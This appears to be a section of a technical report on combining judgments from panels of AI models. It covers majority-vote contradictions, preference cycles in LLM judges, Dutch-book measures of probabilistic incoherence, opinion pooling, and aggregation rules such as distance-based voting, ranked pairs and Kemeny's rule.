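The settlement with the supplier shows how the two effects compare. Suppose again that both conditions hold and each of nine models has a 60% chance of accepting each condition. To imitate correlated errors, suppose all nine models give the same set of answers on 39% of occasions and answer independently otherwise. The correlation between two models' errors on a condition is then 0.39, close to the measured figure.

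| Panel of nine | Majority right about each condition | Majority verdicts contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| All members identical | 60% | 0% |
| Errors correlated at 0.39 | 68% | 21% |
| Independent errors | 73% | 35% |

Replacing the correlated members with independent ones makes the panel more accurate on each condition, but also more likely to accept both conditions while rejecting the deal. The exact figures depend on this simple way of simulating correlation, since real models don't switch between perfect agreement and complete independence.

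Sasahara and colleagues describe a milder form of the same problem, in which adding independent, competent advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes disagreement more frequent. They leave open how independent the advisers on real panels are.

Kopecky and Betz think that the choice between diversity and consistency is mostly theoretical for expert groups. Academic standards largely determine who sits on such a group, and nobody picks the members to achieve a certain level of diversity. The choice is practical for AI panels, because the builder picks the members and can replace one in an afternoon.

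Panels contradict themselves much less often when their members are more accurate. If each of the nine models independently accepts each true condition with a probability of 90% instead of 60%, the chance of a contradiction falls from 35% to about 1.4%, because the members are usually right and therefore usually agree. Diversity threatens consistency more when the evidence leaves room for several reasonable answers, or when no available model is very reliable. A builder might also most want a second opinion in these cases.

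### Cycles inside a single model

Researchers have measured circular preferences in AI models more directly, mostly in models that grade text. In a typical test, a model compares every pair in a set of options, and researchers count how many groups of three form a cycle. If the model chose at random, 25% of these groups would form a cycle on average.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four models to compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle on average. But for each model, between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle, and on one article Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples. On other criteria, up to two thirds of the articles had a cycle. Gupta and Kumar suggest that cycles arise mainly where the summaries are of similar quality.

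In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied decisions with higher stakes. Three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, compared households seeking help with housing and, separately, patients arriving at an emergency department. The models' consistency scores correspond to cycles in about 2 to 5% of triples. Since 500 emergency patients form more than 20 million triples, even the most consistent model's rate implies about half a million cycles.

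The rate stayed roughly constant as the number of households or patients grew. If cycles arose only among options ranked close together, the rate should have fallen, because most triples in a long list include options ranked far apart. Closeness in quality may therefore explain the cycles in the summaries better than those in triage.

A model can produce similar rankings from run to run even when the comparisons behind them are inconsistent. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings on all four sets of cases, but it also had the most cycles on three of them. Pokharel and colleagues sometimes found that the decision stated in a reply favoured one case while the explanation favoured the other. They used a second model to work out which decision the reply supported.

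Reported cycle rates also depend on how researchers count. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that eight small models had an average cycle rate of 44% when judging how engaging six replies in a conversation were. If each pair of replies has one winner, at most eight of the 20 possible triples can be circular, or 40%. The 44% probably includes pairs for which a model changed its answer when the replies were reordered.

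None of these judges is a current leading model, so the rates may not apply to the systems companies now build. The task also matters. Buchanan and Foster found that twelve models choosing between simple investments showed little or no cycling.

### Does voting remove these cycles or add to them?

All of these rates describe individual models. A panel can outvote a member's cycle, but a member's cycle can also tip a close vote. Suppose model A prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. B ranks the options x, y, z. If C gives the same ranking as B, those two decide every comparison and the panel has no cycle. But if C ranks them z, x, y, the panel has the same cycle as A:

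| | x over y | y over z | z over x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | yes | no |
| Model C | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

If B and C rank the three options at random, the chance of a majority cycle is one in three when A's preferences are circular and one in 18 when A has an ordinary ranking. Replacing a circular member may prevent most majority cycles or very few.

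Qian and colleagues conclude that individual inconsistencies tend to average out when several models judge together. Their evidence is indirect. A method that uses the models' degrees of confidence, and works less well when they are inconsistent, generally did better on the combined judgments than on a single model's. They don't report how often the panel's majority judgments formed a cycle.

Such a figure is easy to overlook because panels that grade text usually score each item and rank the items by score. A ranking by score can't be circular, so it hides any majority cycle. When there is a cycle, the ranking has to go against at least one of its majorities, and if the votes are nearly balanced, the order may depend on small details of the scoring method.

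*Beyond Arrow* looks for cycles that can come only from combining rankings. In this study, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that tests 23 language models on 57 academic subjects. The models are the options, and the voters are measures of performance such as accuracy, speed and length of output. In formal logic, for example:

| Measure | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
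| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Most of the measures rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, most rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and most rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Each measure on its own gives an ordinary ranking, so combining them must have caused the cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

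A subject counted among the 51 of 57 if a search through combinations of three measures found any cycle at all, so the figure is not the share of votes that produce a cycle. With 23 models, there are up to 1,771 groups of three models to search for each combination, so finding a cycle is not very surprising. Speed and accuracy also conflict more sharply than two models' opinions usually do. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject, which rules out majority cycles if the number of measures is odd.

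Adding options makes a majority cycle more likely because each new group of three is another chance for one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in its model of voters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. The proof divides the options into small separate groups, each with a fixed chance of a cycle. For example, if three voters rank 30 options at random, the chance of a cycle is at least 43%, even counting only ten separate groups of three. A low rate per triple therefore doesn't make a system safe from cycles if it compares many offers, especially if an opponent writes them.

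### Is a single model already a panel?

Replacing a panel with one model may not remove the problem of combining views. A language model learns from texts by millions of people who disagree, so its answers may combine their judgments much as a vote does.

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson tested this idea in 2022 by training language models on texts from simulated authors, each with consistent beliefs. The models' confidence in a sentence roughly followed the share of simulated authors who accepted it, and their judgments contradicted each other as in the discursive dilemma. Betz and Richardson could trace the contradictions to the simulated authors because they had created those authors' beliefs. Nobody can trace a commercial model's contradictions to its training data in this way.

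Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for signs of the same thing in seven existing models. They asked each model to compare every pair among 50 items many times, with different wordings. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit.

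The usual explanation for circular answers is that a model has one ranking and sometimes makes random mistakes. If so, a model that picks a over b 70% of the time and b over c 80% of the time should pick a over c at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule by more than chance allows on every task, even when the wording and order of presentation stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

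Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Suppose it is equally likely to use the ranking x, y, z, the ranking z, x, y or the ranking y, z, x. It will then choose x over y two thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x, which is the same cycle as in the three-model case.

If that is right, sampling the model repeatedly on each pair and taking its most common answer won't remove the cycle. More samples will make the cycle more certain to appear. Taking a complete ranking from a single reply would avoid the cycle, but another reply might give a different ranking.

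A mixture of rankings often predicted new comparisons better than a single ranking did, but the number of rankings needed varied widely. On the runaway-car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's answers needed only one, DeepSeek-R1 14B's needed nearly the method's maximum of five, and human answers needed between two and three. Needing several rankings does not necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values. On city populations, the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1's answers placed Denver third in two rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference of opinion.

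In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found only one ranking. But a single ranking with random mistakes couldn't explain the cycles there either, so something else must have contributed. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully distinguish several rankings from correlated mistakes. They claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and haven't identified those rankings inside the models.

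A member of a composite system can contradict itself for the same reason that a panel does, which blurs the distinction between a faulty member and a faulty way of combining members. A builder who replaces a panel with one model may only have moved the vote inside the model, where nobody can inspect the individual judgments.

### The missing test

We found no direct test of the discursive dilemma on a panel of current AI models. Liu and Xia (2021) thought it was unclear whether the problem matters much in practice, and *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) still illustrates the dilemma with three hypothetical experts. None of the studies above report how often the majority preferences of a panel of AI models form a cycle.

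The existing panel studies can't show how often panels contradict themselves because they mostly use unrelated questions. Whether one pair of sentences matches has no bearing on whether the next pair does, so even a badly divided panel can't contradict itself. A proper test would use cases like the settlement, with two conditions and a decision that depends on both. The tester would tell the models how the decision depends on the conditions, record the full profile for each case, and count separately the profiles in which an individual model contradicts itself.

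Such a test would be inexpensive to run. If a panel judged 300 independent cases without contradicting itself, the tester could be 95% confident that its true rate of contradiction on cases of that kind was below about 1%. Running the same cases on a panel of similar models and one of very different models would also show whether diversity reduces consistency as much as the simulation suggests.

The choice of cases would matter as much as their number. A random sample shows how often a system contradicts itself in ordinary use, but an opponent will look for questions on which good models disagree, and can test them on publicly available models before putting them to the company's system. A second set of cases, chosen by someone trying to produce a contradiction, would give a better idea of the risk from such an opponent.

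## Does averaging probabilities avoid the problem?

Averaging probabilities can avoid the contradiction in the settlement example. Suppose the three models hold the same views as before with complete certainty. The average probability is then two thirds that the supplier has complied (p), two thirds that the company can do without the warehouse (q) and one third that the company should accept the deal (r).

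Those three probabilities are consistent. They follow from assigning a one-third chance to each of three cases: both conditions are true, only p is true, or only q is true. A majority vote creates the contradiction by rounding the two thirds up to yes and the one third down to no.

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if all of them follow from a single way of dividing 100% among the possible outcomes. If every member's probabilities are coherent, their average is too, because the averaged probabilities follow from the average of the members' divisions. Averaging therefore achieves for probabilities what List and Pettit showed to be impossible for yes-or-no verdicts.

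### How much could a bettor earn from one model?

Bruno de Finetti (1937) showed that if someone takes bets at their stated probabilities, those probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, where a bet's stake is the amount it pays out if it wins.

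In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the next, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. A bettor could buy a €1,000 bet on each of the two ranges for €783.30 in total and sell a €1,000 bet on the combined range for €816.70. The payouts would cancel out whatever the stock did, so the bettor would keep €33.40 on stakes of €3,000, or about 0.011 per euro staked. This is also a measure of the model's incoherence, because at least one of the three probabilities would have to move by 0.011 to make them consistent.

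Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, meaning one stock on one date. They showed each model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

The mean guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the lower figure was about 40 times what rounding alone could produce. Nobody can trade against these forecasts, so the profits only measure incoherence. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

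Further tests, mostly on GPT-OSS-120B, showed how much depends on the questions:

- Linked questions raised the profit. Asking about two stocks jointly, as well as separately, added 0.0024. Linked sets still did worse than loosely related sets with the same number of questions.
- Irrelevant remarks raised it too, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and from a user's optimism about the stock. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also had an effect.
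- Giving the model a count of past returns in each range lowered the profit, but telling it to make the count itself and start from there raised it.
- Asking all 14 questions in one prompt cut the profit almost to zero.

A builder who knows the questions in advance could therefore put them all to each member at once. But Andrews and Sarkar tried this with only one model, and an opponent who asks one question at a time won't supply the full list.

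### What averaging does to incoherent members

Averaging can't make the arbitrage measure higher than the average of the members' own measures. The bets that guarantee the most profit against the averaged probabilities have the same payouts whoever sets the prices, and their cost at the averaged prices is the average of their costs at each member's prices. So the guaranteed profit against the system is the average of what the same bets would guarantee against each member. A bettor who could choose different bets for each member would do at least as well.

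How much averaging reduces a bettor's guaranteed profit depends on whether the models err in opposite directions. Suppose one model gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, while another gives 40% to each. A bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.1 per unit staked against either model, but no profit against their average, which gives 50% to each outcome. If both models give 60% to each outcome, so does their average, and the guaranteed profit is still 0.1.

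Andrews and Sarkar found only a modest gain from averaging up to five answers by GPT-OSS-120B. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so there was little variation to average out. Answers from different models would vary more, but the models may tend to overprice the same events, just as models on a panel share other errors.

The comparison with the members' average is also of little use to a builder who already has one very coherent model. Averaging the best and worst models in the study guarantees only that the mean profit won't exceed about 0.10, some 50 times the best model's own figure.

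### Medians can create a Dutch book

A builder might prefer the median to the mean, because one wildly wrong member can't pull it far. But medians can be incoherent even if every member is coherent. Suppose A and B are events that can't both happen, such as two rival suppliers winning the same contract:

| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
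| Model 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Each model's third number is the sum of its first two, as it should be, and the same is true of the means. The medians for A and B add up to 0.8, but the median for "A or B" is 0.6. A bettor can sell the system a €1,000 bet on A and another on B for €800 in total, then buy a €1,000 bet on "A or B" for €600. The bettor keeps the €200 difference whatever happens, because they pay out €1,000 and receive €1,000 if either event happens, and no bet pays out if neither does.

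Medians can be inconsistent for much the same reason as majority votes. With an odd number of members, a median is the result of majority votes on a series of thresholds. Here a majority of the models put A at 40% or more, but no majority puts it any higher, so the median is 40%. The medians for A, B and "A or B" are settled by separate majorities, and nothing ensures that the three numbers are consistent.

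Theorists proved in the early 1980s that this problem affects every alternative to averaging that works one event at a time. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) give a proof in *Opinion Pooling* that assumes at least three possible outcomes and a rule that keeps any probability on which all members agree. Because A and B exclude each other, the pooled probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B. The only rules that satisfy this for every set of members' probabilities multiply each member's probability by a fixed weight and add the results. Keeping unanimous probabilities then requires the weights to add up to 1, which makes the rule a weighted average.

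### When the members learn something new

Averaging can still produce a Dutch book if the system takes bets both before and after it receives new evidence. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) imagine a company board that disagrees about two new factories, one for anvils and one for balloons. Half the board gives the anvil factory a two-thirds chance of success and the balloon factory one third, while the other half gives the reverse. Everyone agrees that the two outcomes are independent.

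A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both camps put the chance of that at five ninths, which makes the bet worth about $20,560, so the board accepts. A year later the anvil factory fails. The broker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The camps' average probability for that is one half, so the bet seems to be worth $18,500, and the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether the balloon factory succeeds or fails.

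If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a bet on balloons succeeding, with the same result. Each camp on its own would have accepted one of the two possible second bets and refused the other, so neither would have faced a certain loss.

The loss arises because averaging before updating gives a different probability from averaging afterwards. Suppose the board had averaged its members' probabilities for all four combinations of success and failure at the start, then updated those averages when the anvils failed. It would have put the chance of the balloon factory failing at four ninths. The second bet would then have been worth about $16,440, and the board would have refused it.

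Updating the original averages amounts to giving more weight to members who expected the evidence. The camp that was pessimistic about anvils had considered their failure twice as likely as the other camp did, so its view of balloons now gets twice the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew think this is reasonable, since that camp's record is now better. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that an average with fixed weights can avoid the problem in general only if one member has all the weight.

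A composite system that asks its members again after every piece of news, and always weights them equally, is in the same position as the board. The builder could record the probability each member gave the news beforehand and adjust the weights accordingly. This works only if the system asked about that news in advance and its members revise their probabilities as the theory assumes.

A group can also expose itself to a certain loss by averaging some probabilities and calculating others from those averages. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people agree that a coin toss and the weather are unrelated. One gives 25% to heads and 70% to rain, and the other gives 60% and 40%. Multiplying their average probabilities puts "heads and rain" at about 23.4%, but averaging the probabilities each person gives to "heads and rain" puts it at 20.75%. Suppose they price "heads and rain" and "tails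 and no rain" by averaging, and the other two combinations by multiplying. A bookmaker can then buy four bets, one on each combination and each paying $1,000 if it wins, for $947.50 in total. Exactly one bet must win, so the pair lose $52.50. A system avoids this loss if it always averages the members' probabilities for each combination directly.

### Multiplying instead of adding

*Geometric pooling* removes the difference between updating first and pooling first. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each possible outcome and takes the square root of the product if there are two members, the cube root if there are three, and so on. It scales the results so that they add up to 100%. For the divided board, this gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of one quarter. There is then a 50% chance that exactly one factory succeeds, so the first bet is worth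 only $18,500 and the board refuses it. The broker's scheme fails, but the board has turned down a bet that every member wanted to take.

The result can also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who agree that there is a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about how heavy any rain would be:

| | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
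| First forecaster | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second forecaster | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Geometric pool | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.515 |

With only two possibilities, rain and no rain, geometric pooling keeps the 50%. If rain is split into two possibilities, the pooled chance of no rain rises to 51.5%, although both forecasters put it at 50%. If a system chose its list of possibilities to suit each question, a bettor could buy a bet that pays €1,000 if it rains for about €485 under one list and sell it back for €500 under the other. The builder can prevent this by fixing one detailed list at the start, but that is hard for a system that accepts any question. Geometric pooling also gives an outcome zero probability if any one member does, however high the other members' probabilities are.

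*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares averaging and geometric pooling with *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the members' probabilities without taking a root. It argues that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to find the truth. For that purpose, it favours geometric or multiplicative pooling, depending partly on what information the members have.

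Suppose two models start from even odds and each arrives at 80%. If both read the same document, the second answer adds little, and geometric pooling leaves the probability at 80%. If they read different documents with independent evidence, multiplicative pooling raises the probability to about 94%. Averaging would give 80% in both cases. Since models from different companies share many errors, a builder who treats their evidence as independent risks making the system far too confident.

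### Turning probabilities back into verdicts

Users often want a yes or a no, and a system that averages probabilities can give one by setting a threshold. In the settlement, p, q and "not r" each have an average probability of two thirds. With a threshold of 60%, the system accepts all three, so its answers again contradict each other.

The threshold has to exceed a limit that depends on the issue set. If three propositions can't all be true, at most two of them are, so coherent probabilities for them add up to at most 200% and can't all be above two thirds. For ten propositions that can't all be true, the limit is 90%. In the lottery paradox, which Douven and Romeijn used in their theorem on voting rules, the limit can be higher still. With 100 tickets, each has a 99% chance of losing, so even a threshold of 98% is too low.

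Raising the threshold helps only if the builder knows how many propositions could conflict. A system that keeps accepting new questions would eventually need a threshold of 100%, and it would stop giving useful answers long before that.

The company could skip the verdicts and act on the probabilities, weighting each possible gain or loss by how likely it is. If the members have the same estimates of those gains and losses, averaging their probabilities never overrules a unanimous preference, but it can if their estimates differ.

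In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two friends are deciding whether to see a film that may be a nature documentary or a heist story. One likes documentaries, dislikes heist stories and is 75% sure the film is a documentary. The other likes heist stories, dislikes documentaries and is 75% sure it is a heist story. Each values seeing the kind of film they like at 3, seeing the kind they dislike at −5 and staying at home at 0. Going has an expected value of 1 for each of them, so both want to go. But if they average their probabilities, each kind of film gets 50%, and the expected value of going falls to −1 for both, so as a group they stay at home.

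The group's choice also depends on how someone frames the question. If the friends compare only "go" and "stay", without separating the two kinds of film, they agree on the value of both options and choose to go. An opponent who drafts the offer may be able to influence the answer by choosing how much detail to include. A builder can prevent this by giving every member the same figures for what each outcome is worth.

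### Making forecasts coherent

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes an early program for correcting a model's probabilities after it has given them. The program takes a question, writes related ones and asks the model for a probability for each. It then calculates how a bettor could exploit any inconsistencies and returns a corrected probability. Some correction was needed at the time because, on 58% of questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini gave an event and its opposite probabilities at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%.

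The program made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the kinds of question it corrected. It didn't reliably improve consistency on other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate. Even on the kinds it corrected, the answers could remain inconsistent. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording and 70% to a rewording of that. Correcting each answer against the next gives about 55% for the first question and 65% for the second, which still differ.

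In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) instead trained the model itself against a simulated bettor. The bettor placed the most profitable bets it could on a claim and its negation, and on the same claim asked in two formats, one Russian and one English, and the model was penalised for the bettor's profit. In the first experiment, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the median profit from bets on a claim and its negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after ordinary training on facts. But half the runs went wrong because the model became coherent in easier ways, either by giving 50% to everything or by being extremely confident in answers that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

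Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median profit from negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 after ordinary training, and the mean profit from differences between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116. The model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% after ordinary training. The accuracy penalty alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but didn't reduce the profit from differences between formats, so the bettor caused the reduction in the latter.

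These experiments used small models and questions written from templates. When Dragonevskiy used the same settings on a model with seven billion parameters, one run in four collapsed, although a few later runs with other settings were stable. Coherence training also does not correct ordinary factual errors, and this bettor cannot exploit a model that consistently assigns a high probability to the earth being flat.

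Dragonevskiy also gives a reason to doubt that more training on ordinary text will remove the differences between formats. Suppose half the texts assert a claim and half deny it, but three quarters of the formal texts assert it and three quarters of the informal ones deny it. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 75% after a formal question and 25% after an informal one. Anyone who can choose the wording can buy a bet that pays €1,000 if the claim is true for €250 and sell it for €750.

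A builder can make each member's probabilities coherent before averaging, or average first and then move the result to the nearest coherent set. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that the two orders can give different answers when there are more than two possibilities, at least under the measure of distance that goes with ordinary averaging. Under the measure that goes with geometric pooling, the two orders give the same answer. Both orders require the builder to know how the events are linked. As with yes-or-no verdicts, large sets of probabilities are hard to check, and checking only pairs isn't enough. In the median example, any two of the numbers 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 are coherent, but the bettor makes €200 by trading on all three.

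## Which aggregation rules keep a joint verdict consistent, and what does each cost?

A system that has to answer yes or no can't rely on averaging alone, because rounding the averages can bring the contradiction back. It can instead decide all the linked questions together. Several rules do this, but they give different results for the original settlement. In that example, model A accepts p (the supplier has complied), q (the company can do without the warehouse) and r (accept the deal), B accepts only p, and C accepts only q.

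### Voting on the conditions or on the deal

*Premise-based voting* means voting on p and q and working out r from the results. Under this rule, the system accepts the deal, although B and C reject it. *Conclusion-based voting* means voting only on r. The system then rejects the deal but can't give a reason, because it has no position on p or q.

Endriss explains that premise-based voting guarantees complete and consistent verdicts if the premises are logically independent and together settle every other question. The conditions for the settlement meet these requirements, but the claims about the van do not. If the majority decides that the van doesn't need a battery, the premise that a van needing a battery is worth less than €20,000 doesn't settle whether this van is worth less than that.

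Which method is more accurate depends on the facts. Suppose nine models each judge each condition correctly 60% of the time, independently. The table shows how often each method gives the right answer about the deal:

| | Voting on the conditions | Voting on the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 54% | 19% |
| Only one holds | 80% | 96% |
| Neither holds | 93% | 99% |

Voting on the deal works well when the deal is bad because it nearly always leads to rejection. A company might reasonably prefer this method if it would lose little by missing a good deal and a lot by accepting a bad one.

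Premise-based voting can overrule even a unanimous panel, as in List and Pettit's case with three conditions, where each model rejects a different one. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) asks when this can be avoided. If a decision requires all of K conditions, accepting each condition only with more than 1 − 1/K of the votes prevents this. For three conditions, that is more than two thirds.

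Other decisions have no such remedy. Suppose the company should accept a deal that passes at least two of four tests. Model A thinks it passes the first and second, B the first and third, and C the first and fourth. Every model would accept the deal, but only the first test gets a majority, so premise-based voting rejects it. Nehring proves that for decisions like this, any rule that decides the tests separately, other than a dictatorship, will overrule a unanimous panel for some combination of judgments.

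Nehring thinks this objection is serious when the members share an interest in the outcome, but weak when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. A panel of models is more like a court, because the models have no stake in the warehouse. But the company does, and it might well object to a deal that every model advised against.

### Raising the threshold

A system can also demand more than a simple majority for every verdict. The threshold it needs depends on k, the number of propositions in the largest minimally inconsistent subset of the issue set:

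votes required > n × (k − 1) / k

To see why this works, suppose a system with n members accepted k propositions that can't all be true. Together, those propositions would have received more than n × (k − 1) votes, or more than k − 1 per member on average. So at least one member would have accepted all k and been inconsistent.

For the settlement, k is three, which gives the earlier limit of two thirds. A panel with k or fewer members needs unanimity, so with three models the system accepts nothing. Most panels of AI models are small, so this rule will leave them without an answer whenever their members disagree about anything.

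A larger panel can answer more questions. In a panel of seven models, three accept p, q and r, two accept only p, and two accept only q. The threshold is five votes, so p and q each pass with exactly five. As in the example with 30 models, the system affirms both conditions but takes no position on the deal.

### Choosing the closest consistent position

The *distance-based rule* considers every complete and consistent set of judgments and picks the one closest to the members' views. The distance between two sets is the number of propositions on which they differ, and the rule adds up the distances to all the members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* works through the three-judge court case, which has the same profile as the settlement. The table adds the panel of seven:

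| Possible joint verdicts on p, q and r | Total distance, three models | Total distance, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 4 | 8 |
| yes, no, no | 4 | 10 |
| no, yes, no | 4 | 10 |
| no, no, no | 5 | 13 |

With seven models, the system accepts both conditions and the deal. The majority verdicts would be closer to the models' votes, at a distance of 7, but they contradict each other. The system has to reverse one of them, and it reverses the verdict against the deal because that vote was the narrowest (four to three, against five to two for each condition). If the majority verdicts are consistent, this rule returns them.

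With three models, the members' own views tie on distance whenever the rule is needed, because majority voting on the settlement produces a contradiction only with this mix of views.

The rule can also use incomplete or inconsistent answers, which other methods have trouble with. If a model accepts q and r but doesn't answer p, the system can measure the distance to the nearest complete set that fits the model's answers. It can also count the judgments of a model that contradicts itself, without ever adopting that contradictory set as its own position.

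One objection is that the rule counts some disagreements twice. A and B's disagreement about q alone forces them to disagree about r, but the rule counts both and puts their views at a distance of 2. Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins suggested counting the smallest number of changes that turn one view into the other while keeping it consistent at every step. By that measure, the total distance from the panel is 2 for A's view and 3 each for B's and C's, so the tie disappears and the system accepts the deal.

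Double counting also lets an opponent change the verdict. Suppose the law firm that wants the company to go to court gets the system to judge r twice, in different words. Each model gives the same answer both times, but the deal now counts double. A's view is at a total distance of 6 and B's and C's are at 5, so the system rejects the deal. If the supplier instead gets the system to judge both conditions twice, A's view is at 6 and the others are at 7, so A's view wins. Duddy and Piggins's measure prevents this because repeating a question adds no new steps between views.

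The Slater rule, a simpler relative, selects the consistent position that changes the fewest majority verdicts, regardless of how large the majorities were. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) groups the Slater rule with other rules that use only the majority verdicts. On the settlement, the rule gives a three-way tie even with seven models, because reversing any one verdict counts as a single change.

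Endriss gives an example in which the Slater rule does worse than the distance-based rule. Twenty-one judges all accept a conclusion, which appears in two different forms on the list of claims they judge. Ten accept it because of two claims, ten because of three other claims, and one because of a single claim that nobody else accepts. The Slater rule adopts the lone judge's view because that changes only one majority verdict. The distance-based rule adopts the two claims that ten judges accept.

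### Adopting one member's view, or the strongest majorities

Endriss and Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, propose adopting the member's view that is closest to the rest. This takes little computing, and the result is consistent whenever the chosen member is. The rule isn't a dictatorship, because a different member may be the most representative next time. On the settlement, it gives the same results as the distance-based rule: a tie with three models and A's view with seven.

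A system that must adopt one member's full set of judgments can miss a better position that no member holds. Suppose three models judge three unrelated claims, and each rejects a different one and accepts the other two. A majority accepts each claim, and accepting all three would be consistent, but the system has to reject one because every model does.

*Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (De Haan, 2018) describes another rule, which takes the propositions in order of support and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. With seven models, the system first accepts p and q, which have five votes each. "Not r" comes next with four votes, but it contradicts p and q together, so the system accepts r. With three models, p, q and "not r" have two votes each, and the result depends on which two the system takes first.

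Asking the same question twice doesn't change the order of support, so the law firm's trick fails against this rule unless there is a tie. A new question can still change the result if its answer has strong support and conflicts with an answer further down the list.

### Breaking ties

*Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) describes the distance-based rule as complete and consistent, and says it treats members equally but can return more than one result. A builder who needs a single answer has to add a tie-breaking rule. On a panel of three models, that tie-breaking rule decides the outcome whenever the majority verdicts on the settlement contradict each other.

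Each way of breaking ties has a drawback. Letting one model decide gives it more influence than the others. A fixed order, such as preferring to reject deals, treats the propositions unequally, although the company can choose the order to suit its interests. An opponent who learns the order can look for questions on which the models are likely to tie.

Choosing at random treats everyone equally, but the system may then give different answers to the same question. If all three tied positions are equally likely, the supplier has a one in three chance of a yes each time it asks, and an 87% chance of at least one yes in five attempts. The system can prevent this by storing and reusing its first answer.

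The system could also assert only what all the tied positions have in common. In the settlement case, it could say only that at least one of the two conditions holds. This is honest and safe, but it doesn't tell the company whether to accept.

### What these rules do with a cycle

Because a ranking is a set of judgments about pairs of options, rules for judgments have counterparts for rankings. John Kemeny proposed the distance-based one, *Kemeny's rule*, in 1959. It picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements, in total, with the models' rankings. *Ranked pairs* goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. The *Borda count* gives an option one point each time a model ranks another option below it, and the option with the most points wins.

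None of the three rules can resolve the original cycle, in which A ranks the settlements x > y > z, B ranks them z > x > y, and C ranks them y > z > x. Three rankings tie under Kemeny's rule, the three majorities are equal at two to one, and each settlement gets three Borda points. A panel of three models needs a tie-breaker for every cycle over three options.

Suppose three of seven models rank the settlements y > z > x, two rank them x > y > z, and two rank them z > x > y. Majorities prefer y to z and z to x by five to two, but x to y by only four to three.

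- Kemeny's rule picks the ranking y, z, x, which disagrees with the members on 8 pairs. The next best ranking disagrees on 10.
- Ranked pairs keeps the two larger majorities and drops the smallest, which gives the same ranking.
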